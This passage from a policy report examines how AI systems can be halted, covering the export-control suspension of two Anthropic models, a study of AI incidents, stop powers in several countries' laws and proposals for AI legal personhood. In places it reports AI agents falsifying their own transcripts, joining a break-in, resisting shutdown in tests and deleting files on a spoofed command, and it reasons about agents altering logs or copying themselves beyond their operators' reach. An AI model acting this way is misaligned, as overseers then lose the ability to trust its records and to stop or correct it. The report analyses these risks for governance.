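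The law firm Spencer Fane called the outcome a *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The administration's executive order on AI, signed ten days before the letter, had set up only a voluntary process for sharing models before release. Kessler told Congress that companies that don't follow this process now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". Developers therefore have a strong reason to do what officials ask, even if a court would have found the June order unlawful.

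### Weights that people have already downloaded

A similar order would achieve far less against a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because the developer could stop distributing the weights but could not switch off the copies. Taking Fable 5 offline had no effect on Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that reproduced Amazon's demonstration. Its developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese company that has released model weights for anyone to download.

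If people could download the weights, most of the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would also disappear. Some of Fable's safeguards came from training the model to refuse, but the classifiers were separate programs that Anthropic ran, so anyone with the weights could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic's fix in June was another classifier, and nobody could have made the owners of downloaded copies install it.

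The law may not apply to such copies anyway. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that export rules exempt software that has already spread widely. It suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption for Fable 5, but the exemption would fit weights on a public website much better.

Perez describes two other remedies that courts and agencies have tried against unlawful models and that could apply here. One is to order a company to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. The commission had to rely largely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because outsiders cannot easily confirm that no copy remains. Further training can also make a copy hard to recognise. A deletion order would be even harder to enforce against the thousands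 of people who may hold a popular open model than against one known company.

The other is to act against the few services that many people depend on. In 2014 the EU's highest court required Google to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, even though the pages stayed online. A government could similarly tell websites that host models to take one down, or tell cloud companies not to run it. This would slow the model's spread and make it harder to use on a large scale, since the biggest models need expensive machines. But it would not affect someone who already had a copy and their own hardware, or a host in a country that ignored the order, so a dangerous open model can be reliably stopped only before it is released.

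### How regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have a more orderly way to withdraw a dangerous system. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia, and everyone on board both planes died. Three days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred US airlines from flying the plane, and everyone else from flying it in US airspace. The FAA was the last of the main aviation regulators to ground the plane, but it still acted before investigators had established the cause. Its order let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing. An agent halfway through a job on Fable 5, by contrast, would have lost its model between one step and the next.

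The fault involved software that could push the plane's nose down and how that software interacted with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, when it published the corrections every plane needed before flying again.

| Stage | Boeing 737 MAX | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A statute on emergency aviation safety orders | Export-control law, with doubtful authority over use of a running model |
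| Preliminary evidence | Two fatal crashes, with the cause still unknown | A demonstrated bypass, with no known harm and no published assessment |
| Required repair | New software and new pilot training | Not stated in the order; Anthropic trained a new classifier |
| Validation | Regulatory review and recertification | Government tests, known mainly from Anthropic's summary |
| Conditional return | Each plane, once it had the published corrections | Mythos 5 for approved organisations first, then both models after private talks |

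The FAA also acted on incomplete evidence, so it would be unfair to criticise the Commerce Department merely for acting before it was certain. An emergency power would be useless if it required proof of the cause. The important difference is that airlines and passengers knew why the FAA had grounded the plane and could later see what it required. Perez adds that the planes' return depended on evidence that Boeing and the airlines had removed the risk, not on a fixed date or the end of the accident investigation.

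That condition is harder to write for an AI model. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, but many security experts believe no current model can have them. If the government had insisted on them, the suspension would have been permanent. A workable order would have to specify how severe a bypass must be to justify a suspension, and how much a repair must reduce that severity.

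Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale could help regulators explain their decisions, but they should test it themselves before adopting it, because the companies writing it have an interest in keeping their models on sale.

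A careful return to service can take a long time. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for twenty months, while Anthropic's models were back within three weeks. An AI model kept offline for twenty months would probably be obsolete by the time it returned.

### The drilling moratorium

A stop can also be too broad, as a US court found in 2010. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Hornbeck, an offshore services company, sued, and a judge suspended the order. He called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The FAA had better grounds for treating all 737 MAX planes alike, since they shared a design.

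The department still had a reasonable argument. Just after a disaster, a regulator may not know which other rigs have the same weakness, and all of them would keep drilling while it checked each one. But the damage from a general halt can outlast the halt. Perez cites research that estimated the losses at roughly 60,000 Gulf Coast jobs and found that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Some of this damage would probably have followed the oil spill even without a moratorium.

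The order against Anthropic had almost the opposite fault. It singled out two models, but the government never explained publicly how they differed from others that could produce the same demonstration. A judge who wanted each rig assessed separately would probably have wanted that explanation too.

Hornbeck gained little from winning in court. The department withdrew its order and issued another with the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt and awarded more than $500,000 in legal fees, but an appeals court reversed this because the judge's injunction had covered only the first order. If Legion LegalTech had won its case against Lutnick's letter, Lutnick might likewise have been free to send a new one.

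## The legal power to stop an AI system, and how often it is used

No American law written for AI gives any official the power to halt a running system, and few other countries have such a law. The Commerce Department applied export-control law to Anthropic's models. Perez has studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and who has the legal power to do so.

### What a stop requires

Perez starts with the red button that stops an escalator. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People went past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, but McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same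 escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

Perez asks of any stop what people can halt, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The answers are simplest for the escalator. One button halts the whole machine, anyone present may press it, and the evidence is a person in trouble, which anyone can recognise without expertise.

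A chemical plant is harder to stop, because suddenly cutting its power can cause the leak or runaway reaction that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Trained operators have to shut it down in a set order, and they rely mostly on instruments to know when. The worker who first notices a danger may have no authority to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one.

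A machine can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 firefighters put out a locomotive fire on an oil train that its engineer had parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. They shut the locomotive down, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the air supply to the train's brakes. The pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

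An AI agent can raise all of these problems at once. At the computing centre, the scientist may be the only person who can tell that a result is wrong, and only the technician can cancel the job. Stopping the job abruptly could leave files half written. The records needed to justify a halt may also be unreliable, since OpenAI's agents wrote false entries into some of their own transcripts.

### Why stopping one part may not be enough

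An agent also has no single off switch. Its model often runs on one company's servers, while the program that carries out the model's instructions runs on another's. Perez identifies six places where someone could intervene.

| Where someone intervenes | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| The agent's access to a tool or service | Deployer | The program, which may retry or use a different tool |
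| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud company | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program, with requests to its tools already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who can buy them and not what they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

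Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong part from dozens of suppliers. If the model's provider cuts off the agent's access to the model, the agent can't draft new orders, but its program may still send the ones in the queue. If the company shuts down the program's server instead, the queue stops, unless a backup system restarts the program on another machine. Neither cancels the orders suppliers have already accepted. Staff have to cancel those one by one, and they need the agent's records to know whom to call.

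An official who only ordered the company to stop the agent might therefore achieve very little. According to Perez, no law in force provides for stopping the agent at several of these places at once, and none covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

The program is ordinary software, so it will stop if someone revokes its passwords, closes its account or cuts its connection, whatever the model writes. Models have resisted shutdown in tests, so stopping them should depend on controls like these rather than on the model's cooperation.

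Agents can also stop too readily. Perez cites an agent from *Agents of Chaos* that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If anyone can fake a stop command, an attacker can use one to disable the system or take it over.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately answer the same questions about 1,400 incidents. He settled their disagreements by rules he had written after previewing 200 of the incidents but before working through the full set. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

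In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, including one that halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Platforms and cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. Built-in technical cutoffs, the closest thing to a kill switch, made up the remaining 32.

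It is not always clear what counts as a stop. Perez's rules exclude a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then went back to its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez recorded no stop. He did record one when Uber suspended its tests after the Tempe crash, although Herzberg was already dead. Uber's decision may have prevented further harm, but the mall's may have too.

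Perez then asked why nobody had stopped the other 972 systems. He judged that a stop was possible in principle in every case. In 340 cases, a stop was available but no one used it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing: legal authority in 506 and technical capacity in 126.

COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is one of his examples of missing authority. American courts kept using it in bail and sentencing decisions after journalists documented racial bias in its scores. A court could have stopped using it without any new technology, but no institution had the job of reviewing it and withdrawing it if necessary.

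The pattern changes when the incidents are grouped by how autonomous the system was. Perez counts a system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, a definition that includes driverless cars. The figures below for unused stops are calculated by subtraction from his totals.

| | Not agentic | Assists a human decision | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
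| Incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| Stop available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technical capacity missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |

Overall, legal authority was missing more often than technical capacity, but for agentic systems technical capacity was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This makes sense for physical machines, because a court order cannot help when a car has to brake within a second.

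The finding needs two qualifications. First, in 47 incidents involving agentic systems, someone could have stopped the system but did not, which was more common than having no way to stop it. Second, of the 30 cases where the technology to stop the system was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The data also end in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. This is too little evidence to say what usually prevents people from stopping an agent like the ones OpenAI was testing.

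Incidents involving more autonomous systems were more likely to end with the system being stopped, even after Perez controlled for the type of harm. He cannot tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Permits may partly explain the difference, since California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road by suspending two permits.

The coding is also uncertain. Claude and Codex agreed on whether the AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what had stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most incidents had the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez points out that kappa can be too low when one answer dominates.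 But the models agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what had stopped it, so the comparison in the table uses some of the weakest data. Both models could also make the same mistake, and when Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult cases on which they had agreed, he changed the coding of five.

The fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 shows why it is hard to judge whether a stop was feasible. Perez recorded it as a case of missing technology, because the car could not tell a white lorry from the bright sky behind it. But the driver had a brake pedal, so another researcher might have recorded that a stop was available but not used.

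The finding about legal authority depends heavily on deepfakes and similar material. Perez classed these cases as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a law that would make someone remove the material. He also accepts that no technology can reliably screen it out beforehand, so one could fairly call many of these gaps technical. There is no figure for how often the two models agreed on this distinction.

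The database lists reported incidents, and news outlets seldom report a stop that prevents harm, so the 80% figure can't be applied to AI systems in general. The study is better evidence that when people do stop a harmful system, they rarely use a built-in switch.

### Europe's stop button and recall powers

Perez also surveyed forty of the main instruments for governing AI, including laws, executive orders, treaties, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese regulations, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Of these, only the EU's, Vietnam's and one of Korea's apply to a system that is already running. Among the other four, California's requires a company to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered the system so that it can no longer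 label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The survey leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. It therefore excludes California's power to suspend Cruise's permits, though few regulators have stopped an AI system more effectively.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provisions, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed some of them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It delays the rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The rules start even later for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

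| Article | Who acts | What they can or must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, which the provider must build in | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
| 26(5) | The deployer of a high-risk system | Must suspend its own use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and tell the provider or distributor and the authority | Same dates as article 14 |
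| 79–81 | National market surveillance authority | Can order the operator of a risky system that breaks the Act to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can act itself if the operator does not; other member states must follow if the measure is justified | 2 August 2026 |
| 82 | The same authority | Can make the operator remove a risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act | 2 August 2026 |
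| 83 | The same authority | Can restrict, prohibit or recall a system over lasting formal faults, such as missing documents | 2 August 2026 |
| 93 | European Commission | Can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

The Act gives no authority the power to press the stop button or to order the overseer to press it. Perez notes that an authority can act on a running system only by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include "disabling the use" of a system. Under article 79, the operator may have up to fifteen working days to comply. That may be quick enough for a biased hiring tool, but it is too slow for an agent that is deleting files.

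The authorities also have few rules to enforce for now. They can issue an order under article 79 only if a system breaks one of the Act's rules. Some bans already apply, but most of the rules for high-risk systems do not yet. For example, an authority cannot object to a hiring tool's lack of a stop button until December 2027.

Even after the rules apply, much will depend on deployers. A hospital will have to suspend a diagnostic tool if it has reason to think the tool may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. But the provider writes those instructions, and the hospital cannot inspect the model. If the hospital suspends the tool, other hospitals can keep using it until the provider or the authority acts. The Act also requires the button to halt a system "in a safe state" but does not define one, and reaching a safe state can be the hardest part of a stop, as the oil train showed.

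The provider's duties can also pass to a company that is less able to stop the system. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes its provider under the Act. The company that trained the model may still run it but no longer counts as the system's provider. It must give the new provider information and reasonable technical access, though Perez reads this duty as mainly meant to help the new provider show that the system complies with the Act.

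Article 93 comes closest to what the Commerce Department did in June. It would let the Commission order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market. A developer that refused could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike Lutnick's letter, Article 93 is a published rule written for AI models, so developers can see in advance who may give the order and how large the fine could be. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

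### Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has the broadest emergency power on paper. Under article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt the shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to use a function it was never required to build. Perez also doubts that a power spread over the whole central government would work in an emergency, because nothing settles which agency should act.

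A second Korean law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order an AI company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The law mentions emergency shutdowns once, in a provision that funds research into how to make them work.

Perez considers Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law on who must do what. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the government. The responsible agency can also order a temporary suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act.

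Systems already running in Vietnam have at least a year to comply with the law. In the meantime, the agency can ask for their suspension if it decides they risk causing serious harm, even if they haven't caused any yet. The provisions Perez describes give it no similar power over newer systems. This seems backwards, because officials know less about how a new system will behave.

Chinese regulations let regulators order a company to suspend a generative AI service if the company refuses to correct illegal content or the circumstances are serious. Under rules that took effect in July 2026 for AI that imitates human companions, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service itself and keep the relevant records. Perez found no other law in force that addresses what to preserve when a system stops. Such a rule might have prevented MJ Rathbun's operator from deleting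 the records.

### American orders and bills

Executive Order 14,409, the administration's June order on AI, gives nobody the power to stop a system. Its voluntary process would let developers show the government their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and this part of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order gives security tasks to five senior officials without putting one in charge, and the separate order against Anthropic's models came from a department not represented among them. In September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, but Perez found nothing in it about halting a system.

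State laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California makes developers of the most powerful models report critical safety incidents, which include some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. New York will have a similar rule from January 2027. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours, but neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

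California nearly went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every version under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Few other proposals take account of the harm a shutdown can cause, although suddenly losing a model could badly hurt organisations that depend on it for security or medical work.

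The most direct proposal in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the act would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely.

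Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these measures in an emergency. It would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A company that defied a shutdown order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records. It has gone to a subcommittee and is not law.

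Press coverage linked the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, though a draft of the bill is dated 13 July. The bill probably would not have prevented the break-in. According to Tom's Hardware, the emergency power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, but most of OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased prototype and did limited damage. Officials also could not have ordered OpenAI to stop agents that nobody yet knew were OpenAI's. The company could already switch them off, so a duty to keep that ability would have changed little. The bill's other main requirement is a duty to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). That duty might have helped more if it had covered the warnings in May and June.

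The bill is easier to justify for a company that has never planned how to shut a model down. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one supporter points out that no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut their models down. Another argues that developers with good controls will "ship faster" because customers will trust them with more important work. That may be true, but it is also a reason to expect such developers to build the controls without a law.

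Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and the draft became public in October. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A judge would therefore decide before the model was stopped, whereas the Kill Switch Act would let officials give the order themselves. This would protect a company from an unexplained order like the one Anthropic received in June, which could not have met this test on the evidence the government has published. However, officials who suspected a serious danger would have to leave the model running until they could prove it, and safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak.

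Without a legal duty, companies follow their own policies. Perez examined those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found commitments to delay developing or releasing a dangerous model, but none to halt one already running. In August, for example, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. Nobody outside the company had to approve the pause or its limits.

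A court can also order a company to stop an agent, but Amazon has so far failed to stop Perplexity's shopping assistant this way. The assistant, part of Perplexity's Comet browser, logs in to a customer's Amazon account and shops there on the customer's instructions. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian hacking laws, alleging that the assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if it had the customer's, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The injunction never took effect, because the courts suspended it during the appeal, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit set it aside. The appeal judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win, because the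 customer accesses Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's tool. The court rejected Amazon's latest challenge on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the assistant can keep shopping while the case continues in the lower court. The ruling concerns hacking law and does not settle whether Amazon may block the assistant by technical means or sue over its terms of service.

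## Proposals to make the AI system itself liable

Most of the laws described so far place liability on a person or company behind an AI system. An alternative is to give the system legal personality, so that a victim could sue it in its own name and collect damages from its own money. Companies already have this status without being human, which is why List compares AI systems with them. If an agent could own money and lose it in court, it might bear some of the consequences of its actions, which would reduce the accountability asymmetry.

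### Europe's "electronic persons"

The idea entered European politics in May 2016 with the European Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), by Luxembourg MEP Mady Delvaux. The following February, Parliament adopted a resolution based on it, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The resolution argued that robots become less like simple tools as they gain autonomy, and that existing law might then fail to identify anyone liable for the harm they caused.

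In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several solutions, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Under one option, manufacturers, owners and users could limit their liability by paying into a fund. The last option, meant for "the long run", was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

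The proposal was more cautious than its reputation. The resolution created no law and stated that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also defined a smart robot as having at least some physical form, so MJ Rathbun, which was only software, would not have qualified.

More than 150 experts nevertheless signed an open letter in April 2018 calling the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). By June, 257 had signed (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). The signatories rejected three existing kinds of legal status as models for robots. They argued that treating a robot like a human being might give it rights that conflict with human rights, and that treating it like a company or a trust would not work because those need people to run them.

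The signatories also thought the proposal overestimated what robots could do. That criticism is less convincing now that agents have organised a break-in among themselves. Their point about companies is stronger, because someone would still have to act for an electronic person in court.

The Commission's expert group on liability, the New Technologies Formation, concluded in 2019 that the new status was unnecessary because people or existing companies could generally answer for the risks, even those of fully autonomous systems. The European Parliament then abandoned the idea in its 2020 resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, which it adopted by 626 votes to 25. The resolution called for operators of high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable, and for several operators of the same system to be jointly liable.

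Some lawyers thought Europe had dismissed legal personality for AI too quickly. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, argued that Parliament was wrong to reject it. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* criticised the Commission's experts for excluding electronic personality altogether and for saying too little about compulsory insurance.

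### How a claim against an agent would work

Parliament never designed the status in detail, but the other options in its 2017 resolution supply most of the parts. A working scheme might have five steps:

1. **Registration.** The owner enters the agent in a public register under its own number. The entry shows who paid into its fund and any limit on what the fund will pay.
2. **Money.** The owner or manufacturer pays into the fund, buys insurance for the agent, or does both.
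3. **Representation.** A named person or firm receives claims and handles the defence, since the agent has no address where a court could send documents.
4. **Judgment.** The victim sues the agent. If the claim succeeds, the fund and the insurer pay.
5. **Renewal.** The registrar suspends the agent until someone refills the fund.

The first step is harder for software than for robots, because it isn't obvious what to register. If each running copy counts as a separate person, a company that starts ten thousand agents needs ten thousand funds. If the underlying model is the person, an accident caused by one customer's agent could use up the money meant for people harmed by other customers' agents.

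The second step matters most to victims. The New Technologies Formation pointed out that legal personality could in theory consist only of duties, but that this would be useless in practice because an entity without assets cannot pay compensation.

### Who pays when the fund runs out

Suppose a property company uses a registered agent to run the heating in an empty office building, and has put €100,000 into the agent's fund. On a freezing night the agent turns the heating off to save energy. The pipes burst and flood the shops next door, causing €2 million of damage. The table shows who would pay under different rules, assuming the company is solvent and has no insurance of its own.

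| Who is liable | Agent's fund | Agent's insurer | Company | Shop owners' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | €100,000 | – | – | €1,900,000 |
| Agent only, with €400,000 of insurance | €100,000 | €400,000 | – | €1,500,000 |
| Agent first, then the company | €100,000 | – | €1,900,000 | none |
| Company only, with no legal personality for the agent | – | – | €2,000,000 | none |

If only the agent is liable, the shop owners bear nearly all the loss. If the company has to make up the shortfall, the shop owners recover everything, but they would have done so even if the agent were not a legal person. The company then loses €2 million whether or not the agent is a legal person, because the money in the fund came from the company. The New Technologies Formation reached the same conclusion about a driverless car liable for its own accidents. If the car had enough assets to pay as much as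 existing law requires, making it a legal person would be "a mere formality".

Limiting liability to the fund also weakens the company's reason to prevent the flood. Suppose an alarm system costing €30,000 a year would cut the annual chance of such a flood from 3% to 1%. It would prevent an average of €40,000 of damage a year (2% of €2 million), which is more than it costs. A company liable for the whole loss would therefore buy the alarm, but a company that could lose only the agent's fund would save an average of €2,000 a year (2% of €100,000) and would not buy it.

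Insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer charges less for a building with an alarm. In this example, the alarm would pay for itself only if the fund and the insurance together covered at least €1.5 million. The insurer would also need to know how much the alarm reduced the risk. Insurers usually estimate this from past claims, which are a poor guide to an agent whose model changes every few months.

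Compulsory insurance does not require legal personality. A car is not a legal person, but its owner has to insure it. The 2017 resolution would similarly have required robot manufacturers or owners to buy insurance.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use electronic persons to avoid liability. People have long used companies this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a pedestrian severely injured by a taxi sued Carlton, a shareholder in the company that owned the taxi and in nine others. Each company had two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that dividing the business this way and buying only the minimum insurance did not by themselves make Carlton personally liable.

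A business could divide its work among agents in the same way, and registering another agent would cost much less than buying two taxis. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot's words, but the argument might have succeeded if the chatbot had been a legal person with a small fund. Victims would then try to hold the company behind the agent liable, which the New Technologies Formation called "piercing the electronic veil". That would bring back the litigation over the liability of people and companies that the new status was supposed to avoid.

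### The case for letting agents own property

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case for legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They are concerned more with giving powerful AI systems a reason to cooperate with people than with compensating victims.

If an AI system has goals that people do not share, people who discover this have good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The system can foresee this, so it has a reason to deceive them or disable their controls first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if neither acted against the other, but neither can trust the other to hold back.

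Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make enforceable contracts and bring certain lawsuits. A system could then sell its work and spend the proceeds on its own goals. As long as humans and the system both expected to gain from future trade, each would lose something by attacking the other. A court could also take property from a system that owned some. The proposal doesn't require deciding whether the system is conscious.

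The argument depends on the system having lasting goals and valuing future trade more than what it could seize. A system powerful enough to take everything might have little reason to keep trading. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* takes no firm position on legal personality for AI, but notes that it could also make AI less safe by letting systems legally accumulate resources and concentrate power. The rights might therefore work best while AI systems still need to trade with humans, but they could also help the systems become powerful enough not to need that trade.

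A more limited form of legal personhood avoids some of these risks. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. A legislature could let people sue an agent and require it to have a fund, without letting the agent choose how to spend the money. The legislature could also withhold rights to free speech and continued existence, which would address much of the open letter's concern about human rights.

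Maritime law already gives ships some parts of legal personhood without the rest. In some cases a claimant can sue a ship itself, and the court can hold the ship and sell it to pay the claim. This is useful when the owner is abroad or hard to identify, because the claimant only has to find the ship. Likewise, if an agent with no known owner kept money in an online account, a court might be able to seize the money without learning who had started the agent.

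This is probably the best practical argument for making an agent liable, but it covers few cases. The agent must have money that a court can reach. MJ Rathbun had no known assets, and an operator who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to register an agent and pay into its fund. If the owner is known, it is simpler to sue the owner.

### Giving an agent something to lose

A fund can compensate victims without deterring the agent. The threat of losing the fund would influence the heating agent only if it cared about keeping the money or being allowed to continue operating.

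DeBardeleben objects to creating such a motive because a system with something to lose has a reason to resist shutdown and hide its faults. He accepts that penalties could work if people could impose them reliably without giving the agent new reasons to evade control, but he thinks this condition is hard to meet.

Fining an AI agent can give it a reason to hide its violations. Suppose an agent values the benefit of breaking a rule at €10,000 and would lose its whole €100,000 fund if caught. On average, it loses more than it gains if the chance of discovery is above 10%. But the agent could make the violation worthwhile by bringing that chance below 10%, for instance by altering its logs. Employees have the same incentive, but few of them write all the records that an investigator would use. Some of OpenAI's agents made false entries in their transcripts even though they had no fine to avoid.

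The best reply to DeBardeleben is that an agent may have a reason to keep running even if nobody gives it one. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve if the agent isn't switched off, and some models have already resisted shutdown in tests. Refusing to give such an agent property would not remove its reason to evade control and, as Salib and Goldstein argue, would leave it with less to lose by doing so.

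The penalties could also be ones that don't threaten the agent's survival, such as a court taking part of its fund or a regulator barring it from certain work for a month. The operator could stop the agent for inspection at any time without reducing the fund, so that a stop would not be a punishment. An agent that cared only about its fund would have no reason to resist being stopped, though it would still have a reason to hide evidence of a breach.

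This reply works better for agents that already have lasting goals, because it offers a way to manage a motive that developers have failed to remove. It gives no reason to create that motive in an ordinary agent, such as one that runs the heating. It also leaves a conflict between compensation and control. An agent that could freely spend enough money to cover a €2 million loss could also rent servers and run copies of itself where its operator could not stop them. The money would have to be kept out of the agent's reach, which would limit the trading that Salib and Goldstein want it to do.

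If an AI agent could sue over being switched off, an operator who needed to stop it quickly might hesitate while a lawyer checked whether the shutdown was lawful. Any law that gave agents rights would therefore have to state explicitly that stopping an agent does not wrong it.

### US states that have ruled it out

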